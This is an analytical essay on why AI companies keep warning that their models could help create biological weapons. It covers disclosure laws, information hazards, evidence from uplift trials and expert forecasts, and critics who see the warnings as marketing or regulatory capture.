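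New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the amendments brought the act into line with California's and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to enforce it and make further rules. Developers should therefore be able to reuse much of what they write for California.

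The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires signatories always to assess four risks, including CBRN. Signatories send a safety report to the EU's AI Office before putting such a model on the market, and generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They only have to publish summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers that breach the underlying duties.

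None of these duties applied when Amodei testified in 2023 or when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so the law cannot explain the earlier warnings. The law mostly made an existing practice compulsory. A company could once choose to stop publishing weapons assessments, but now it would also have to stop selling its best models in California or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the state laws may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an order by President Trump that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard".

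The disclosure laws result in a steady supply of official documents, and reporters, campaigners and the companies themselves can take warnings from these at any time. But the laws do not require anyone to give interviews or write essays.

### Unmet requests and new listeners

People tend to repeat a warning when they haven't got what they asked for. In July 2023 Amodei wanted Congress to require safety tests before AI models were released. More than three years later, Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, reported growing calls for the US government to review new models and set safety standards, in place of voluntary consultations between companies and officials. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needed to know that the most powerful models were "being reviewed for high-end national security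 risks". His request was close to Amodei's, though he doesn't run an AI company.

Anthropic's policy can give it a reason to repeat its warnings. If it concludes that the AI industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and it justifies going ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, its next risk report must describe what it did "to raise public awareness of the relevant risks" and to encourage regulation. The requirement applies only in those circumstances, but when it does, a year without public warnings would look bad in the report.

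Warnings are also repeated because the audience changes. A senator who took office in January 2025 did not hear Amodei's testimony, and someone who first used a chatbot last month has probably never read a system card, so a repeated warning can be new to them. People who follow AI closely hear the warnings many times, and they are also the most likely to write that the warnings have become repetitive.

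### How one statement becomes many

News coverage also repeats the warnings. After OpenAI executives spoke to Axios in June 2025, Fortune published an article about what they had said. A reader of both sites would have seen the warning twice, although OpenAI had made no second announcement.

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), the geographer Roger Kasperson and colleagues, including Ortwin Renn and Paul Slovic, compared news of a danger to a signal that passes through a series of stations, each of which can strengthen or weaken it. Anthropic's September 2026 report on five biology cases is an example of this process.

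The process begins with an event or somebody's description of one. Outsiders had only Anthropic's account of the five cases.

The account then reaches what Kasperson and colleagues called amplification stations, such as scientists, public agencies, reporters, campaigners and groups of friends. Each station selects some details, drops others and adds context. In their Axios article, Bettelheim and Owens opened with that week's "dire warnings" about AI destroying humanity before turning to the biology cases, which made the cases seem part of something larger. They also passed on Anthropic's reassurance that the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

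Next, people interpret what they have heard. They rely on mental shortcuts, discuss it with people they trust, and consider what the event suggests about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues called its signal value. A small accident with an unfamiliar technology can cause more alarm than a large one with a familiar technology because it suggests that nobody has the new technology under control. A blocked chatbot request can have high signal value even though it harms nobody.

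People act on how they interpret a risk. Voters press their representatives, customers leave, and officials promise a review. These reactions then have wider effects. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths, but it led to stricter regulation of the whole American nuclear industry and greater public opposition to it.

Finally, the reactions become news and the cycle starts again. When Representative Casar responded to Anthropic's report, Common Dreams had a new reason to write about the report. Kasperson and colleagues thought that a large volume of information could make a risk seem greater, however accurate the information was. Twenty accurate system cards could therefore raise concern even if the twentieth added nothing to the first.

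Social stations can also weaken a signal. Radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in homes, causes many lung cancers but has rarely caused much alarm. The anthropologist Steve Rayner worried that the metaphor of amplification implies a true level of risk that society then distorts. This is a serious problem for AI and biological weapons, because there is no agreed estimate of the risk. In its safety report on the model Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". The theory of social amplification helps explain how one announcement leads to a week of alarm, but it cannot show whether the alarm is excessive.

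### Why the warnings stay general

The warnings seem repetitive partly because developers leave out many of the details that would distinguish them, to avoid information hazards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, described several types in *Information Hazards* (2011). A data hazard comes from specific facts, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without instructions. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already known. Bostrom argued that an attacker has to search among countless ways to do harm, and that experts who worry publicly about one of them shorten the search.

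*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), by Gregory Lewis and colleagues, applied this thinking to biology. It advised scientists to consider possible hazards before starting a project, to ask how much the results would help both good and bad actors, and to release information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. An AI developer following this advice might tell a government biodefence office exactly where a model had been useful, but tell the public only that the model had raised concern. Amodei's offer of private briefings to senators in 2023 followed the same logic. Because the developer withholds the exact findings, which differ from one model to the next, its public warnings are much the same every time.

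The best-known evidence for an attention hazard comes from al-Qaeda. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the organisation, wrote a memo about chemical and biological weapons. Alan Cullison, an American reporter, found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul in 2001. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easily people could make them. Al-Qaeda then began a small weapons programme, but it had not produced a usable biological weapon when the US-led invasion of Afghanistan disrupted it in late 2001.

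This is one memo by one man, and the programme's failure shows that being interested in a weapon is far from being able to make one. Still, the memo is rare direct testimony that public worry influenced a terrorist group's plans. It is also awkward for the companies, because al-Zawahiri said he had noticed a general message, repeated often, that such weapons were easy to make. Leaving out technical details does not make such a message less noticeable. A general warning that chatbots could soon enable novices to make biological weapons avoids a data hazard but may well create an attention hazard.

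A developer could reply that the idea is now so familiar that one more statement hardly matters. This is probably right in late 2026, after years of headlines, so the memo is a better argument against the first warnings than against the latest ones. New details could still do damage, for example by showing which model is most useful or which safeguard is weakest.

### The objection to secrecy

When companies keep frightening evidence secret, outsiders cannot tell which companies have such evidence and which have none, because both kinds can publish the same general statement. Outsiders also cannot find mistakes in evidence they have never seen.

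Lewis and colleagues discuss a case from 2013, when researchers in California reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin. They withheld its genetic sequence because existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it. When other scientists were later able to study the toxin, they found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise it. Withholding the sequence was reasonable given what the researchers believed, but it also made their error harder to discover.

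One response is to let trusted outsiders see what the public cannot. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who receive almost unredacted risk reports, publish their opinion of the reasoning and say whether the public redactions were justified. But the policy requires this review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it, so that model's biological assessment did not require one. The company says it wants to make outside review a regular practice, and the trust that helps oversee the company can request a review. SB 53 offers a weaker check by requiring a developer that redacts a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full text for five years.

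A company can also publish its test results while keeping the questions secret. OpenAI's card for Astra gives the model's scores, the levels that OpenAI would find concerning and the results of human experts. In it, OpenAI also admits that two of the tests may now be too easy to be informative. These details show sceptics that the High classification rests partly on tests that OpenAI is thinking of retiring, but they are of little use to an attacker. Information hazards are therefore a good reason to withhold the questions and the model's answers, but not to withhold everything.

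There is also an argument for withholding details when in doubt, because a company can publish a harmless detail later but cannot take back a dangerous one. The argument is weaker when the company has reasons for secrecy other than safety, as it often does. Anthropic's policy, for example, also allows redactions to protect trade secrets, personal privacy and the company's legal position. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be "very high-level".

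## How strong is the evidence behind the warnings?

AI models outscore most specialists on some written biology tests, and in controlled trials they have helped people write better plans. The evidence that they help beginners do practical laboratory work is much weaker. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these trials with more capable ones, so even good evidence goes out of date quickly.

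### The missing comparison, 2023

The early public evidence was thin. In spring 2023, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 warned that the model could collect public but hard-to-find information and explain it in terms a non-expert could follow. This claim, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists later revisited in a critical article, was mainly about saving time. It did not show that anyone could do something with GPT-4 that they could not have done without it.

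The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made a more detailed criticism that year in the essay *Propaganda or Science*. 1a3orn checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models, found no good evidence for the ban in any of them, and called the long list "an illusion of evidence". The best citations were statements by Anthropic, based on data that nobody outside the company could see. The rest led back to a single experiment, which had no control group of people attempting the same task without AI.

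Without a control group, nobody can tell whether a search engine would have done just as well. Some researchers who had published this kind of work accepted the point. One team that had studied open models agreed that, without a group using Google, its results did not show that current models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The team replied that it was mainly worried about future models, which would make fewer mistakes. That worry was reasonable, but an experiment on 2023 models could not confirm it.

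### The first controlled trials, 2024

RAND soon ran a study with the missing comparison. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how teams played attackers planning a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot. The researchers found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. None of the plans was viable, and all scored "somewhere between being untenable and problematic", according to a passage quoted in the forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*.

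The RAND study had an important weakness, which Walsh (2024) described in the Bulletin. Some teams struggled to get past the chatbots' safety features, so partway through RAND added a team that was very experienced with language models. Its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that the make-up of a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. With so few teams, one unusually able group could easily hide a modest effect of AI or make it look as if there was one.

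In January 2024, OpenAI published its own trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some participants had only the internet, and the others also had a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

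Both trials were fair evidence about the models of 2023, but those models are now several generations old. People still cite the trials as evidence that chatbots offer attackers nothing new.

### Test scores and written plans

Scores on written tests rose quickly after that. The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025, measures how well a model can work out why a virology experiment has gone wrong. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and virologists answered those in their own specialities to provide the human scores. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of these virologists, according to a post by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

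This is strong evidence of knowledge, but the test was not meant to measure what a user could do with that knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists three things the test does not directly assess: whether a model is willing to give harmful help, whether anyone could carry out the work, and how much a user's experiments would improve. Scores are not always comparable either. Beam's developers, for example, used only the 107 of 279 questions that had no images.

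Models also helped beginners with written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9 times. They also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of them.

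Anthropic's 2025 trial of written plans for acquiring a biological weapon was closer to the task the warnings describe, but each group had only eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The accounting firm Deloitte, rather than Anthropic, graded the plans. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, whose GPT-4 trial was by then a year and a half old.

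### What happened in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of practical work, held in summer 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, while the other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone on five tasks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

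The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) did. With so few successes, the difference means very little, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

Partial results slightly favoured AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On one of these, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 stages, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the stage. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to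 2.62.

AI may have made a difference even though the trial found "no significant difference." The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It was much better at ruling out a very large effect than a moderate one.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began. It would be hard to argue that the industry got the result it wanted, since people have quoted the trial both to raise alarm and to reassure.

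The result surprised specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30% and 40%.

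### How both results can be true

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), by a researcher at the University of Virginia, compares the two trials published in February and finds their results consistent. AI was very helpful with written tasks but only slightly helpful with laboratory work.

One reason is that an expert has already done part of the work by writing the test question, which describes the problem in technical language and includes the details that matter. A beginner in a laboratory may not know which details matter, what to ask next, or when an answer is wrong. On one of Active Site's tasks, the models often made mistakes, and people with AI asked for the right materials no more often than people without it. The people with AI had received four hours of training in using it, but 40% of them never showed a model a picture of their work. Those who used the models most did no better on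 the one task where the researchers could check this.

Biologists also object that much laboratory skill is tacit, learned by watching and practising rather than reading. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, who ran the small pilot in 2025, wrote that skill rather than knowledge is often the main barrier for an untrained person. Both groups of Active Site's participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which gives this view some support.

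However, the trial also gave a reason to doubt the objection. The researchers had expected the task with the 55% success rate to be hard because it depended on tacit skill, yet more than half of the beginners managed it without AI. Some practical skills may therefore be a lower barrier than biologists assume.

An attacker needs more than skill. Active Site gave its participants an equipped laboratory and materials, and divided the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to find a place to work, obtain materials without attracting attention, join all the steps together and then use the result. A group would also have to work together in secret for months. A person who passed every task in the trial would therefore still be a long way from having a weapon, and the trial did not measure how much AI helps with any of these further steps.

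In other ways the trial may understate the danger. A determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better, and would now have access to newer ones. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Help for people who already have skills

The practical-skill objection is much weaker for trained biologists. There are far fewer of them than untrained people, but they have less to learn because they can already do the laboratory work, and they are better at spotting a model's mistakes. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the risk depends on whom the tools help most.

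Anthropic has tested such people in recent trials. In a late 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates did about twice as well on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, experts with the model scored 0.64 out of 1, and those without it scored 0.37. This difference was statistically significant, unlike those in the 2024 trials. But the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

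These results help explain why Anthropic's warnings about skilled users have become stronger. In June 2026, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The same month, it wrote, with some uncertainty, that its smaller model Sonnet 5 would give "limited" help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons. In September, it still judged that its best model could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon.

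The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported in 2025 that models had overtaken PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments, and that models with tools such as web search could increasingly automate parts of the design work. But there seems to be no published laboratory trial of how much AI helps trained biologists. This is probably the most important gap in the evidence, because they would probably reach a dangerous level of ability before beginners.

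### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Researchers have asked experts for probabilities several times, and the answers have ranged from a fraction of 1% to more than 20%, mostly because the questions differed.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Parry and colleagues asked a similar question when they surveyed people about the Active Site trial. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combined past cases with expert judgements in a simple model of attacks by individuals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 kinds of risk. Axios has cited this survey by MIT FutureTech and the University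 of Queensland.

| Study | What the estimate covers | Estimate | Under other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | A human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test |
| Parry and colleagues | A human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, in 2028 | 0.3% | 0.2% after learning the Active Site results |
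| GovAI | An epidemic caused by a lone attacker, in any one year | 0.15% | 1.0% if AI makes many more science graduates capable of an attack |
| Saeri and colleagues | A catastrophe from cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm using AI, by 2030 | 21% | 12% with practical, cost-effective safeguards |

The 21% figure covers cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and explosives as well as biological weapons, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a biological attack. A catastrophe also need not kill anyone, because the definition includes losses of more than $100 billion and severe damage to something intangible such as democracy. An expert who expected a very costly cyberattack but no biological attack could have given a high number.

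Some of the coverage obscured this. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened by putting the risk of mass harm "that could kill millions", or of AI with dangerous weapons abilities, at one in five, and gave the full definition further down. Saeri and colleagues gave a range of 15% to 27.5% around the average and cautioned that the figures summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies, but Axios' article on AI leaders' private fear of a pathogen introduced the same survey with "The experts aren't hedging". The experts also gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with safeguards. They may have been very worried about everything, or people may find it hard to give very small probabilities in this kind of survey.

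The forecasts of epidemics are more relevant to the warnings, but they include accidents, such as a leak from an ordinary research laboratory where nobody had used AI. The 0.3% therefore covers all human causes, and the experts thought it would rise to 1.5% if a particular advance in AI occurred.

o3 had already matched a top team of virologists on the test by April 2025, although most participants had expected AI to do so only after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. When Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group later in 2025, the median estimate of the annual risk was still 0.3%, not 1.5%. The groups and questions differed, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but it suggests that forecasters who knew what AI could do didn't think the test score alone had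 made an epidemic five times as likely.

Specialists underestimated how soon models would pass a hard written test, then overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory trial. They also disagree widely about the risk. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put it at 0.005% or lower and a quarter at 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference. Their estimates moved noticeably closer together after they learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts.

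Even a small probability can justify a lot of spending on prevention. GovAI estimated that raising the annual probability from 0.15% to 1.0% in its model would cause an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year. Most years would have none, but a rare year might have more than a million. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought safeguards would reduce the risk. They put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus, but at 0.4% if governments also required DNA suppliers to screen their orders and AI companies kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks.

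### Which claims the evidence supports

In the 2026 trials, people with AI did far better on written work than people who had the whole internet and plenty of time. The old objection that a chatbot only repeats what is on Google is therefore no longer true for this kind of work. Amodei was right that models were starting to supply knowledge that is hard to find by searching.

Developers can also defend the statement that they cannot rule out meaningful help to beginners, because Active Site's results are compatible with both no help and more than a doubling of success on a typical task. But the claim is weak, since a company can truthfully make it as long as the trials are small. Larger trials would do more to settle whether AI meaningfully helps beginners than another round of written tests, many of which the best models now pass.

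Amodei's figure of "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" goes further than the public laboratory evidence. He was describing Anthropic's own measurements in mid-2025. Active Site tested models from the same period, and its best estimate was 1.4 times. The plausible range includes doubling but not tripling, at least for beginners doing the kinds of task in the trial. Anthropic may have measured something else, such as the quality of written plans.

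No public study shows that AI can take a beginner all the way from an idea to a working weapon. None has tested the whole process, since a realistic test would be dangerous and probably illegal. News stories go beyond the evidence when they describe chatbots as enabling people with no scientific background to make such weapons. The five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September show what some users asked for, but not how much difference the answers made.

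The sceptics' strongest claim, that AI gives attackers no real help, has little support either. It rests mainly on trials of models from 2023 and on a laboratory trial that was too small to detect a moderate effect. After seeing the Active Site results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only slow progress. They predicted that if someone repeated the trial with newer models, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated how much AI would help in the original trial, but most forecasters have underestimated how well AI does on written tests.

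## Do the warnings serve the companies that issue them?

A company can benefit from telling people that its product might help someone make a weapon. Critics accuse AI developers of using such warnings to advertise, to obtain rules that hurt their rivals, and to draw attention away from harm that AI already does. The companies' lobbying, spending and product decisions partly support each accusation. But some of those decisions were expensive and are hard to explain as publicity, and the companies have not all wanted the same rules. In the 2026 US elections, Anthropic backed one political network and OpenAI's president funded that network's main opponent.

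Most of the critics are thinking of extinction, job losses or AI that improves itself, so their arguments do not always apply to warnings about weapons.

### Danger as advertising

The Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI?* (March 2023) argued that the startups selling AI wanted people to fear it. In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, had already given the name "criti-hype" to a related habit, criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims about a technology but presents them as threats. Someone who warns that chatbots will brainwash voters, for instance, has accepted that chatbots are extremely persuasive. Vinsel was writing mainly about academics and journalists, but Vice's podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to people with something to sell.

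Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings about AI's dangers might help sell it. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and they will get their money back only if people use it in most parts of their lives. Buyers therefore have to believe that AI is extraordinarily powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Such a technology, Serazio writes, "can surely handle some work emails". Serazio thinks the warnings work as a sales pitch whether or not anyone intends them to, and that the risks may also be real. Evidence that the speakers are sincere would therefore not refute this version of the charge.

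Competitors have made the accusation too. After Anthropic withheld Mythos, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Anthropic was using fear to market it, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Mythos is a poor example of fear-based marketing, because outsiders could check some of its results, and OpenAI issued a similar cyber warning about Astra within months.

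Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a much-repeated story from GPT-4's system card. OpenAI left out the human prompts and interventions, which made the model seem more independent than it was. The magazine suggests that companies volunteer such frightening material because it is "the best advertising money can't buy". That was a fair point about GPT-4's card in 2023, but California law now gives large developers less choice about whether to disclose.

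Other critics connect the warnings with the stock market. In early June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had filed preliminary applications to list their shares, while also warning about AI systems that design their successors. In *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP article in The Star, the academic Gary Marcus said their talk of a slowdown seemed like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm a public backlash. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* gives a different commercial reason for the warnings: if AI is dangerous, perhaps only a few companies can build it safely, and investors should fund them. Anthropic had raised $30 billion in February 2026.

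Even if the warnings are meant as advertising, they have annoyed many people whose goodwill the companies need. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that even officials who favour AI wished its leaders would talk less about catastrophe. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei complaining about his "panic-inducing commentary". Several AI chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, reports that many people in the industry think AI needs "better marketing", a view he rejects. Their view suggests that they do not consider the warnings good marketing.

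Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). But people who oppose local data centres mostly mention the environment and quality of life, so weapons warnings probably had little influence on these votes.

The backlash only partly weakens the charge that the warnings are marketing, because a message can frighten voters and still attract investors or business customers. But the companies do not seem to believe that danger appeals to ordinary consumers. Serazio examined more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment.

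Weapons warnings also seem unlikely to help sell office software. Warnings about biological weapons could appeal to a drug company, because a model that worries biosecurity experts is presumably good at biology. In its June 2025 post, OpenAI warned about biological weapons and also described the benefits of AI for biological research. Cyber warnings have more obvious commercial value, since a model that finds dangerous software flaws is useful to anyone with software to protect.

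### Early beliefs and worried employees

Some of the speakers held these views before they had anything to sell. In a blog post in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, though he thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI risk to 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. But the research paper he co-wrote that year was about accidents, so it shows an early concern with AI safety rather than weapons.

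These early statements are good evidence that neither man invented his worry to promote a chatbot, but they don't rule out that business has affected how often or how strongly each man expresses it. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has a reason both to warn about it and to start a company that builds it.

Employees say similar things. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). If critics treat even a resignation as part of a campaign, an employee can do almost nothing to convince them that a warning is sincere.

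Coxon was not alone. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Employees usually own shares, so they have a financial interest in their companies. Daniel Kokotajlo is a stronger case. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Kokotajlo was mainly worried about losing control of AI, so his case is also only indirect evidence about weapons warnings.

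Employees of the large companies also work with new models for weeks before the public sees them, as Axios pointed out in September 2026. Some warnings may sound like hype because they are about a model that nobody outside the company has used. But a company that was exaggerating could give the same explanation.

### Rules that rivals cannot afford

Regulatory capture happens when an industry or some of its firms shape rules to their own advantage. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's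 AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

Sacks made a more precise economic argument in November 2026, when Amodei proposed federal rules. Audits and risk assessments are largely fixed costs, which a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb. Businesses that adapt many small models for particular customers cannot spread those costs in the same way. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would consume 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue, but half of revenue at a startup with $40 million.

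Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun have been more concerned about the warnings' effect on open models. Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. In November 2025, after Anthropic had described a hacking campaign carried out largely by AI, LeCun told a worried US senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him, and that their aim was to regulate open models out of existence.

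This version of the charge fits misuse warnings especially well. Anthropic can watch for suspicious requests and ban accounts, but a developer cannot do either once people have downloaded its model's weights. A law requiring every developer to monitor its users would therefore be a manageable expense for Anthropic but could prevent competitors from releasing open-weight models at all. The inability to monitor users is also a valid safety argument against releasing a dangerous model openly, so a company that makes this argument could be protecting the public, its market or both.

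The accusers have interests of their own. Sacks has invested in technology startups, and LeCun worked until late 2025 for Meta, then a leading American developer of open models. But people without a stake in those businesses share part of their worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to deny that AI needs regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

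The proposed rules exempt most startups, which answers Sacks's complaint fairly well. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with large revenues, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei proposed mandatory testing only for models above a certain amount of computing power. The exemptions are a weaker answer to Ng and LeCun, because a large open-weight developer could still be above the threshold. Legislators could also lower the threshold later, and safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and modify.

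*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks thinks the companies should slow down on their own and that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline them. Liability would cost a startup less upfront than an approval system, but it is a poor remedy for a mass-casualty attack because no startup could pay the damages.

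Anthropic's warnings coincide most clearly with its commercial interests in its campaign for export controls. Amodei wants the US to tighten its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would slow Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic by offering cheap, downloadable models. The policy would also cost the chip maker Nvidia sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has questioned Amodei's motives, and Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei furiously denied wanting to control the industry. Although the policy helps his company, Amodei did not adopt it in response to the recent success of Chinese models, since he already supported chip controls when he testified to the Senate in 2023.

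### Future dangers and present ones

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies automated decision-making, accuses AI companies of using the warnings as a distraction. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares them with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to findings about the harm of smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives avoid regulation in a different way, by talking about enormous future dangers. In Kayser-Bril's view, this makes present harms seem small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

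Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a sequence of events in Europe. In early 2023, politicians were negotiating the EU's AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes. That spring, technology leaders signed public letters about losing control of civilisation and about extinction. By September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of the extinction statement and praising voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. She later pushed to weaken much of the act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this together. He thinks it more likely that they noticed the story worked.

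Kherroubi Garcia (2026) also argues that talk of danger helps keep regulators away. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, told AFP that the real danger was already here, in job losses, surveillance and concentrated power.

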